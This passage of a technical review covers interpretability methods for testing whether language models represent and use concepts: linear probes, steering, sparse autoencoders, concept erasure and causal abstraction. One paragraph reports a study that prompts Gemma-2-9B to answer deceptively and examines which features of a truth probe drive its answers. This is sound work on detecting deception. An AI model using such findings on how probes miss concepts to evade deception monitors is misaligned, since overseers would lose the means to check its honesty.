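| 64 | 97% | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Searching for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked on the networks with 256 activations (97%) but also failed on the two smallest sizes. As a positive control, Csordás and colleagues ran the linear search on equally small networks that do not receive their own previous outputs as input. That search succeeded, so small size alone did not cause the failures.

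In the small networks, the gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the activations, closed gradually over the sequence. This suggested that the networks store the symbols from all positions along the same directions but at different scales, much as the number 374 holds three digits at scales of 100, 10 and 1. No linear function of a number gives its last digit, because that digit cycles from 0 to 9 as the number grows. To replace a symbol, the researchers subtracted its vector and added the new symbol's vector, both multiplied by a scale learned for that position. This edit worked 83% to 87% of the time on the two smallest network sizes.

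The small networks went on to repeat the sequence, so they must have kept it even though the linear search failed. When a concept has no such obvious effect on behaviour, the researcher has no sign that the search has missed it. The experiment tested exchanges, not probes, so a linear probe might still have decoded some of the symbols.

Only the larger networks had separate directions for each symbol, so a linear search may be least reliable in weaker models, where people most want to show that a concept is absent. However, small recurrent networks on an artificial task provide only limited evidence about small language models, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison on transformers of different sizes.

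### Steering a model towards an answer that cannot be decoded

The last step of a language model multiplies its final activations by the unembedding matrix to score every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to the activations of an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It involves no training, so it cannot learn the concept by itself, but it detects only information that is already in the format of the model's output.

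*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the logit lens with steering on 12 tasks, such as naming the capital of a country, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To steer a model, Nadaf added a multiple of a function vector to its activations for a bare question. The function vector was the model's average activations on prompts with worked examples minus its average on prompts without them. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded more than 10% of the time and the lens did not, contrary to the expectation that steering would fail wherever the lens failed. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens ranked it among the top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of the questions at any layer.

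Nadaf then trained a probe with a hidden layer, together with a control probe on shuffled labels. It recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. On the first letter of a word in an instruction-tuned Gemma model, for example, the lens scored 8.1%, the probe 91.2% and the control 34.6%. In these five cases the activations did contain the answer, in a form that the lens could not detect. (The counts in the paper do not quite agree, since a separate check lists 14 cases instead of 10.)

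The other five cases are weaker evidence of absence than they seem. Three of them concern the usual colour of an object. There are so few common colours that a probe can nearly always include the right one in its top ten without using the activations, and the control probe scored at least as well as the real one. The test could not have detected colour information even if the activations contained it.

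The scores for steering and for the lens are also not quite comparable. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, usually up to five, but counted the lens as correct only if it gave that word as the very next token. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's prediction of the next token. For capitals on Llama, it still scored at most 7.8% after steering, which suggests that the model often wrote something else before the answer.

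All of these tests were for the *answer*, and none of the decoders were used to identify from the activations which of the 12 tasks the model was doing. Nadaf argues that a function vector acts as an instruction, such as "give the capital", and does not contain the answer "Paris". One reason is that the lens decodes even very effective function vectors into meaningless tokens. But a failure to find "Paris" leaves open whether the model represents the relation between a country and its capital. Testing for that would require a probe trained on the type of question.

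### The case for linear search

Starting with linear probes still makes sense because they need less data than flexible probes, and their successes are more informative about the network. Some encodings that look nonlinear also turn out to be linear once the researcher finds the right labels, as happened with Othello-GPT.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) goes further and argues that the transformer architecture makes linear encodings necessary. Attention heads pass information between positions through linear maps, and the unembedding is also linear. If such a map reads out a feature by computing w·h, where h is the list of activations and w is fixed, then adding a vector perpendicular to w to h does not change the result. The map can therefore detect the feature only along w, which is the same for every input.

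The argument is correct but narrower in scope than the title. It applies only to features read out by a linear map, so it cannot rule out features that another part of the network reads. Transformers also contain nonlinear layers between the attention heads, and these can combine several directions, as a two-layer probe does.

A linear probe can miss information that the network itself reads nonlinearly. In the same paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20% right (guessing would give about 1%). In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in circles, and there the linear probe succeeded as well. An ordinary language model has a linear output step, so whatever separates one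 next token from another has to be linear by the final layer, but a concept that only the nonlinear middle layers use may never be encoded linearly.

### Superposition

Even a linear encoding may be spread over thousands of activations. In superposition, a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Write the activations as

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and zᵢ is its strength, which is usually zero. Measuring the activations along dⱼ gives zⱼ plus interference from every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap dᵢ·dⱼ.

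Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, the interference has a standard deviation of √50/64 ≈ 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 then almost always correctly separates cases where feature j is present at strength 1 from cases where it is absent. With 1,000 other active features, the standard deviation is 0.49 and the same threshold is right only 84% of the time. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features are active at once.

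In such a layer, the concept may not correspond to any single neuron, so inspecting neurons one by one can miss it. A linear probe can still find the concept's direction if the researcher has labels. Sparse autoencoders are trained to find such directions without labels. This seems to offer a simple test of absence, in which the researcher trains an autoencoder and checks whether any of its features represents the concept.

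### Why a feature may be missing from the list

The autoencoder's list of features may be too short to include the concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., Anthropic, 2024) describes autoencoders with up to 34 million features for the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but features for only about 60% of them were found in the largest autoencoder. Rare concepts are likely to be left out because they contribute little to the training error. Omitting a concept that appears in a fraction p of tokens with strength a adds only about pa² to the average squared error, so using the feature for an equally strong but more common concept would reduce the error more.

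An autoencoder can also lack a feature for a general concept because its more specific features already include that concept. Barez and colleagues list this problem, called feature absorption, among the known failures of autoencoders. Training penalises an autoencoder for every active feature. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both apply to "short", so the autoencoder would normally need two active features. It can reconstruct the activation equally well with one if its feature for "short" points along the sum of the two directions and its feature for "starts with S" stays off. If the same happens with every word that starts with S, no general feature remains. Likewise, an autoencoder could have features for bluffing at cards and for forged documents but none for deception, even though a linear probe could decode deception from the activations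 in both cases.

The concept may also be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Templeton and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was unexplained. If the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a single direction would account for about 0.02% of it, so the unexplained part could contain many concepts. Researchers can test this by subtracting the reconstruction from the activations and training a probe on what is left. A concept with a circular code may also lack a single feature that represents it, because the autoencoder tends to divide the circle among several features.

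If labels are available, an ordinary probe is usually a better test than a sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), cited by Saurez and colleagues, found that autoencoder features do not consistently outperform simple linear baselines on probing tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that partly random autoencoders were almost as useful for probing as fully trained ones, which gives no reason to expect better results from autoencoders.

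Autoencoders are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to label. Engels and colleagues used one to find a circle representing the days of the week at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and the same circle also worked well at layer 6. When they moved the activations there to another day's point on the circle, the new answer scored an average of 2.32 higher than the old one. When they used a circle from an ordinary probe trained at layer 8, the two answers scored about the same.

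A feature in the autoencoder's list can be a good lead if later tests confirm it. If the list has no feature for the concept, that adds very little to the evidence from a failed linear probe, because the probe already covers every direction in the layer, including those the autoencoder left out.

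## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A concept can be perfectly decodable from a network that makes no use of it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a tiny example. Their network takes three whole numbers i, j and k and outputs the sum. Its three hidden units are

u₁ = i + j, u₂ = i + j + k, u₃ = k

and its output is 0·u₁ + 1·u₂ + 0·u₃. For the input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe can read i + j off the first unit without error, but if someone overwrites the 5 with 0 or 500, the output is still 9, because the first unit has an output weight of zero.

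Geiger and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT after training it to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. Probes could decode the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location they tested, but replacing the activations with those from another input changed the answer as expected at only a few. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy also found that their networks encoded linguistic properties that could not help with the task.

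The addition network's output depends on i + j even though it does not depend on the first unit, because i + j is also part of the sum in the second unit. Overwriting one copy of a concept therefore tests only whether the network uses that copy. To test whether the network uses the concept at all, a researcher has to remove it from all the activations at once.

### Erasing a concept

An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

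1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Remove from the activations every direction to which the classifier responds.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until the latest one does no better than always giving the most common label.

Erasing a concept by repeatedly removing the directions a linear classifier uses to predict it can take dozens of rounds, and each round removes about as many directions as the concept has labels. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 rounds for 18 parts of speech removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

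The paper's own method, LEACE, needs only one step:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the activations h. The matrix W whitens the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated, and W⁺ reverses this. P keeps only the whitened directions that covary with the labels. LEACE subtracts the part of the activations that varies linearly with the concept. For the 18 parts of speech, it removes 17 dimensions.

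In the addition network, i + j averages 9 if the inputs are random digits. Erasing i + j with LEACE subtracts (i + j) − 9 from each of the first two units. For (2, 3, 4) this difference is −4, so the units change from 5, 9 and 4 to 9, 13 and 4, and the output changes from 9 to 13. The erasure correctly shows that i + j matters to the output. The network does not compute i + j as a separate step before adding k, but the erasure cannot show this.

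After LEACE, the average activations are the same for every value of a categorical concept. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the probe's output, if and only if these averages are equal. The proof uses the same argument about averages that explained why linear probes could not learn the colour of Othello discs. LEACE changes the activations less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit (with a constant added) that makes the averages equal.

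The guarantee concerns loss, so a difference may still show up under other measures. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can be informative under AUROC even when the averages are equal. Suppose an activation is always 0 when a concept is absent, and when the concept is present it is −1 in 90% of cases and +9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so a trained linear probe gives the activation a weight of zero. But a threshold set by hand at −0.5 would classify 95% of a balanced test set correctly. A trained probe's loss is therefore not enough to check an erasure.

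### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the final layer's activations with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Because any damage to the activations might lower accuracy, they also ran a control in which they removed as many random directions as INLP had. The table gives their results in percent for words that BERT could see in its input.

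| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
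| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Erasing the coarse parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that something in the erased directions matters. Erasing phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, although probes could decode them well. The evidence that grammatical relations matter is weak, although Elazar and colleagues count them among the important properties. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, which ruins the predictions whichever directions are removed, and accuracy was only 5 points lower than when random directions were removed.

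In a second control, the researchers gave the erased label back as an extra input and retrained the output step. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations must have removed other information too. A full recovery is weaker evidence that nothing else was removed, because the retrained output step can make up for some of the damage. Retraining with the extra labels added 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased.

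The result for phrase boundaries depends on the task and the layer. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, and it hardly needs grammar to predict a word that is already in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect was larger when they erased phrase boundaries from the middle layers. The table alone therefore supports only the claim that BERT's output step does not use phrase boundaries to predict words that are in its input.

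Averages over a test set can also hide large effects. With the words hidden, erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions. On a test set with few conjunctions and other function words, parts of speech would have looked much less important.

### Why an erasure may change nothing

The simplest reason is that the activations still encode the concept, as they did after 20 rounds of INLP on BERT. A new probe trained on the edited activations will detect this if the remaining encoding is linear.

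A nonlinear encoding can survive a perfect linear erasure. Suppose again that a layer encodes whether a tile's disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, and whose turn it is, with all four combinations equally common. The average activations for black and white discs are already equal, so LEACE has nothing to remove and leaves the activations unchanged. The network's behaviour therefore can't change, even if later layers combine the two variables to get the colour. This means that an erasure that barely alters the activations can't show whether the network uses the concept.

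Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the network cannot be using the information "to begin with". As Belrose and colleagues mention, this holds only if the probe is at least as powerful as the rest of the network. Nonlinear information is much harder to erase than linear information. Erasers built to defeat one family of nonlinear probes have not worked well against others, and Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can defeat all of them without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

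The network may also restore what the researcher removed. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one layer of BERT, ran the later layers as usual and probed them. When the words were visible and the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, probes of the later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than in an intact network. The later layers could have recovered most parts of speech from the identity of the word, which the erasure was not meant to remove. They could also have used the special markers at the start and end of the text, which the researchers had left unedited.

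Erasing the concept at every layer makes such recovery harder. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer's activations, run the edited activations through the second layer, fit LEACE again there, and so on. The order matters because each edit changes the next layer's input, so erasers fitted separately on the intact network might miss some of the concept. Even with scrubbing, a layer can still recompute the concept through its own nonlinear steps and use it before the next erasure.

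Copies of the same information cause a similar problem. If a network reads subject number from two places and either is enough, removing one copy won't change its behavior, but removing both will. Some networks seem to hold copies far apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied Emu3, a model trained on text and images. They found directions in both early and late layers whose removal hurt the same tasks to nearly the same relative extent (r = 0.97), and they suspect that these are redundant copies of spatial information. Neither copy could fully substitute for the other, though, because removing either one hurt performance.

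When one component is removed, others that normally contribute little can also compensate. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found this after removing an attention layer from a language model, and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) later removed single attention heads and found such self-repair in several families of models, though it was imperfect and varied a good deal between prompts. Since repair is usually partial, a large enough test may still detect some loss, but a small test could easily miss it.

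### Why an erasure may change too much

If a concept is correlated with something else the network uses, erasing the concept damages the other feature too. Suppose that one activation holds a concept z and another holds a feature q. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The network uses q and ignores z. After LEACE, the activations must be uncorrelated with z, so q becomes

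q − 0.8z

which has a variance of only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The network's behaviour gets worse, and someone could conclude that it was using z.

When z and q are correlated in the data, any complete linear erasure of z also alters q, because an intact q would still help predict z. LEACE leaves q alone if it is fitted on data in which z and q are uncorrelated. This requires knowing what q is, as with the correlated features that Kumar and colleagues studied.

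Methods for erasing a concept also differ in how much else they damage. Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models, then measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). LLaMA 7B's score rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that does not account for correlations between features. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. They conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that they would have overestimated this reliance if they had used only the older method.

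LEACE may itself have led to an overestimate of how much the model relies on parts of speech. Pythia 12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, while a predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could presumably still have used those frequencies. The scrubbing probably disrupted other computations too, perhaps because the edited activations were unlike any that the later layers had received in training.

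Random directions are also a weak control, because most of them carry little of the activations' variation. A concept's direction may carry much more, so removing it changes the activations more. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a control that removed the same amount of the activations' squared length. They were testing whether the direction that separates text from images in a multimodal model also matters for text-only tasks. In one such model, Chameleon-7B, removing this direction at one layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on navigation puzzles and raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. In a separate comparison over eight layers, removing the real direction lowered accuracy by 15.2 points more on navigation than on logic. With the matched controls, the drop on navigation was on average 1.9 points smaller than the drop on logic.

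Testing an erasure on tasks that don't need the concept helps check for general damage. If the erasure harms only tasks that plausibly need the concept, general damage is an unlikely explanation. In two other models, Zhang and colleagues could decode spatial information from the part that interprets images, but removing the corresponding direction there harmed all kinds of tasks. That result does not establish whether the models use the spatial information or something entangled with it.

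Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, cite Canby and colleagues (2025) for the requirement that an intervention be both complete and selective. A complete intervention removes all of the target concept, and a selective one leaves everything else intact. Both are measurable with new probes. One simple way, with accuracies before and after the erasure, is

completeness = (before − after) / (before − guessing), for the target concept

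selectivity = (after − guessing) / (before − guessing), for another concept

Suppose that an erasure reduces a probe's accuracy on subject number from 95% to 53%, and on tense from 90% to 80%, with guessing at 50% for both. Its completeness is 93% and its selectivity towards tense is 75%. If the model then chooses the wrong verb form more often, the loss of tense might be part of the reason, so high selectivity matters most for a claim that the model uses number. If its choices don't change, the damage to tense doesn't matter, but the missing 7% of completeness might have been enough for the model to go on using number. High completeness therefore matters most for a claim that the model doesn't use it.

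### Decodable variables that did not control behaviour

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of removing one. If adding a probe's direction has no effect, the model may not use the concept, or it may use a copy stored elsewhere, as happens when someone overwrites the first unit of the addition network. In several experiments from 2026, probes could decode variables, but steering with those variables did not control behaviour. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the experiments' controls.

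*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always giving the more common label. The abstract calls the 71.6% figure balanced accuracy, but balanced accuracy was 62.3%. Liu then tried to correct the failures by adding fixed directions to the activations, but none of 29 configurations improved accuracy on 1,273 questions. The same code successfully steered the model's refusals (p = 0.008), so the lack of improvement was not due to a simple programming error.

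Although steering with the failure signal did not work, erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by an average of 0.3 points. About 88% of the signal's direction coincided with a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers, so the erasure may have damaged whatever the model needs to answer correctly. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the model represents this kind of failure specifically. The probe was also only 5 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, so it provided little signal for steering.

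People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, and less after one they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether this distinction affects how Gemma 3 4B gambles. They computed a direction for "settled" from 756 pairs of prompts at layer 18, and it also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts. They then added the direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs in both cases, and the median change was zero. If the direction controlled risk-taking, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects.

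The positive control here was much less convincing than Liu's. Walsh and Barkett asked the model whether each outcome was open or settled while steering it with a version of the same direction. Adding the direction raised the share of "settled" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 12.0%. Accuracy was near chance throughout, and some prompts contained the instructions twice by mistake. Because the intervention hardly changed the model's answers about the concept, it is a poor test of whether the concept affects the model's wagers.

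A third experiment failed at an even earlier point. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A linear probe on the first layer of its language component could predict how much of a task remained (R² = 0.95). The researchers edited the activations there to make the robot seem 20% further along. The robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the demonstration, but probes on the following layers detected no extra progress either, so the edit had evidently not reached those layers in a usable form. The later layers could still depend on progress. The test was also small, with only five demonstrations.

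Tiwari and colleagues started from a probe for truth whose direction was already known to influence the model's behaviour, and tested which parts of the direction were responsible. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for 16 random features.

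The gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers picked the first group of features for its effect on the answer. When they chose features on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, with 28 features per group, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, so the features that only the probe favoured mattered far more than random ones. A probe's direction can evidently mix features that the model uses with others that it mostly doesn't, so a weak effect from steering with it is little evidence about the concept as a whole.

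### How the fitting of the probe affects the result

Whether a probe's direction affects behaviour can even depend on a technical setting. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared linear regression probes with and without ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight that the probe gives to each direction is

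weight = covariance with the concept / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without regularisation, λ is zero.

Suppose that a direction the network uses has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the concept. Another direction, which the network does not use, has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.01 with the concept, perhaps by chance. Without the penalty, the probe's weights on them are 0.25 and 1, so it points mainly along the unused direction. With λ/n = 1, the weights are 0.2 and about 0.01, so the probe points almost entirely along the one the network uses.

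Emneby and colleagues trained probes for people's birth years on 8,000 prompts in Llama-2-7B. They replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to match. With the unregularised probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 with the best regularised probe and 6.4 with a direction trained specifically to shift the answer. The regularised probe fitted its own data less well (an error of 0.25 against 0.07) but was much better at changing the model's behaviour.

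Testing a probe on new data often exposes this problem, but not always. On held-out birth years, the unregularised probe's error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the regularised one. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the unregularised probe was about ten times more accurate than the regularised one even on held-out data, yet intervening with it had almost no effect on the output. Some of the regularised probes' success is due to selection, because Emneby and colleagues picked the penalty that gave the best intervention results. The experiments covered only numerical concepts, whereas most probes predict categories.

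A concept that the network relies on can look unused if a researcher steers with an unregularised probe or removes only that probe's direction. After removal, the researcher could train a new probe and would find that the concept is still decodable. Steering has no such simple check, so it is safer to try a range of regularisation penalties. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty with the best intervention results. Someone arguing that a concept is *not* used should report the largest effect from any penalty.

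### What a claim of non-use requires

To show that a language model does not use a concept X when it answers a certain kind of question, a researcher would need to erase X from every layer where it is decodable, working from first to last, and at every position in the text, including special markers. After the last erasure, the researcher would train new probes at all of these layers. If any probe can still decode X, or later layers have restored it, the experiment has not yet tested the claim.

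The test questions must be ones that a model using X would answer differently from a model that doesn't. BERT's predictions of visible words were a poor test of phrase boundaries because a model can make them without using phrase boundaries. It also helps to report results separately for the kinds of question where X should matter most, since an average can hide a loss as large as the one on conjunctions.

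The procedure also needs a positive control, and subject number is again suitable. If erasing number with the same method makes the model choose "wave" much more often after "the man with the children", the method can detect use of at least one linearly encoded concept. If the model's choices stay the same, the absence of an effect for X is little evidence that the model doesn't use X. It also helps to check that erasing X changes the activations by more than a trivial amount, because otherwise the model's behaviour is guaranteed to stay the same.

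The result should include an upper bound on how often erasing X changes the network's answer, not just a finding that the effect wasn't statistically significant. If erasing X changes the answer to 4 of 1,000 questions, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.9%. Whether a rate below 1% counts as "not used" depends on the stakes. A model that uses X in one conversation out of 200 still uses it, even if erasing X would barely change its benchmark score.

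The hardest requirement is to verify the removal with nonlinear probes. A sufficiently powerful probe can nearly always recover the concept after a linear erasure, so it is again reasonable to use probes about as powerful as the remaining layers. If these probes cannot recover X after the erasure and the positive control succeeds, there is a good case that the model does not use X on these questions. If they can recover X, the experiment supports only the narrower claim that the model does not need a linear encoding of X to answer as it does.

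## Matching the network to an algorithm that contains the concept

Erasing a concept, such as i + j in the addition network, can show that a network's output depends on it, but not what role the concept plays. Causal abstraction is a stricter test of whether the network uses the concept. The researcher writes a short algorithm with the concept as one of its variables. They then swap part of the network's activations between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's does when the variable is swapped.

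Someone who claims that a network does not use a concept would like to show that the network matches no algorithm containing that concept. Whether they can depends on how freely researchers may search for a match.

### One swap, step by step

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match (a = b and c = d) or neither does. The obvious algorithm has one variable for whether a = b and another for whether c = d, and compares the two.

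Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give hand-picked weights for a network that solves this task for numbers. Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), h₃ = max(0, c − d), h₄ = max(0, d − c)

The first two units add up to p, the distance between a and b, and the other two add up to q, the distance between c and d. The remaining layers compute

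output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

which is zero for "yes" and positive for "no". (It fails only if neither pair matches and one distance is more than 199 times the other.)

An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input and a source input, then copies some activations from the source run into the base run.

| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (2, 2, 5, 7) | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.02 | no |
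| Source (1, 4, 6, 6) | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0.03 | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0 | yes |
| Base with only h₁ from the source | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.02 | no |

In the base input, the first pair matches and the second doesn't. If the algorithm takes its value for a = b from the source, both comparisons are false and the answer becomes "yes". Swapping in the source's values for the first two units also changes the network's answer to "yes". This supports the hypothesis that the two units hold the variable together and counts against the hypothesis that h₁ holds it alone. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, that lead the network and the algorithm to the same answer.

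### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely give a variable its own units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it answers "true" if the units' values add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives values of −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first input from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should produce "true", but copying the first unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which means "false". If the researcher undoes the rotation, copies the first input, and then restores the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the network answers "true".

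Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically:

1. Freeze the network, choose a layer and decide how many dimensions each variable of the algorithm gets.
2. Compute z = Rh for a base and a source input, where h is the list of activations and R is a rotation, at first an arbitrary one.
3. Replace the base's values in the variable's dimensions with the source's, rotate back and run the remaining layers.
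4. Compare the answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer.
5. After training on many pairs, measure the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied this to networks they trained on hierarchical equality. The table gives accuracies for layers of 32 units, with 16 dimensions for each variable. Guessing would score about 50%.

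| Variables in the algorithm | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b and c = d | 99% | 67% | 53% |
| a = b only | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| The identity of a | 49% | 55% | 52% |

Without a rotation, the best match for the first algorithm was 73%. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training swaps, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

The second algorithm has no variable for c = d, yet it matches the first layer as well as the algorithm that has one. So even a perfect match with an algorithm that lacks a concept is no evidence that the network doesn't use the concept. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of it.

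A perfect match can also wrongly suggest that a network represents a concept. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a perfect match in a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The matched variable records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation could split the same activations into the identities of the two words with 97% to 98% accuracy, so that layer apparently stored the two words and not the relation between them. In the hierarchical equality networks, the same check scored about 50%, which suggests that those networks did store whether a equals b.

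### A map that does the work itself

The method also works with invertible functions other than rotations. Any such function is called an alignment map (unrelated to AI alignment). A more flexible map can find variables that no rotation would reveal, but it can also create variables that were not in the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate values. D₁ records whether a = b, and D₂ records the final answer, computed directly from the four inputs. The output copies D₂ and no later step uses D₁, so overwriting D₁ never changes the answer.

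The two values can instead be recoded as D₁ and E, where E is 1 if D₁ and D₂ agree and 0 if they don't. This loses no information, because D₁ and E together determine D₂. For the base input (2, 2, 5, 7), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so E is 0. If we take D₁ = 0 from the source (1, 4, 6, 6) and keep E = 0, D₁ and D₂ must still disagree, so D₂ becomes 1 and the circuit answers "yes". The algorithm predicts the same answer, and it matches the circuit on every other swap too.

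The circuit now appears to use D₁, although nothing in it reads D₁. The dependence comes from the map, which recomputes the answer when it turns D₁ and E back into D₂. No linear map could do this, because E is an XOR with its values reversed. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on the class of maps one allows.

### Any algorithm in any network that does the task

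Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted map can always do something like this. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all texts and all digital images do.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible answer.
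- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Then, for any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map gives every swap between real inputs the effect that the algorithm predicts.

The proof turns the map into a look-up table. Each input has its own activations, so the map can give each input a code number and write that number into every coordinate. Suppose the base input has the code 17 and the source input has 42. After a swap, the coordinate for the variable a = b holds 42 and the others hold 17. No real input produces this mixture, so the map can turn it back into any activations that are not already taken. The mixture identifies both inputs and so determines the algorithm's output, which means the map can send it to activations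 that make the network produce the same output.

There are always enough such activations. The third assumption provides one setting for each answer, and slightly different settings give the same answer because the network is continuous. The fifth assumption is needed for inputs without a swap. The map and its inverse cancel out for these inputs, so the network gives its own answer, which must already be correct.

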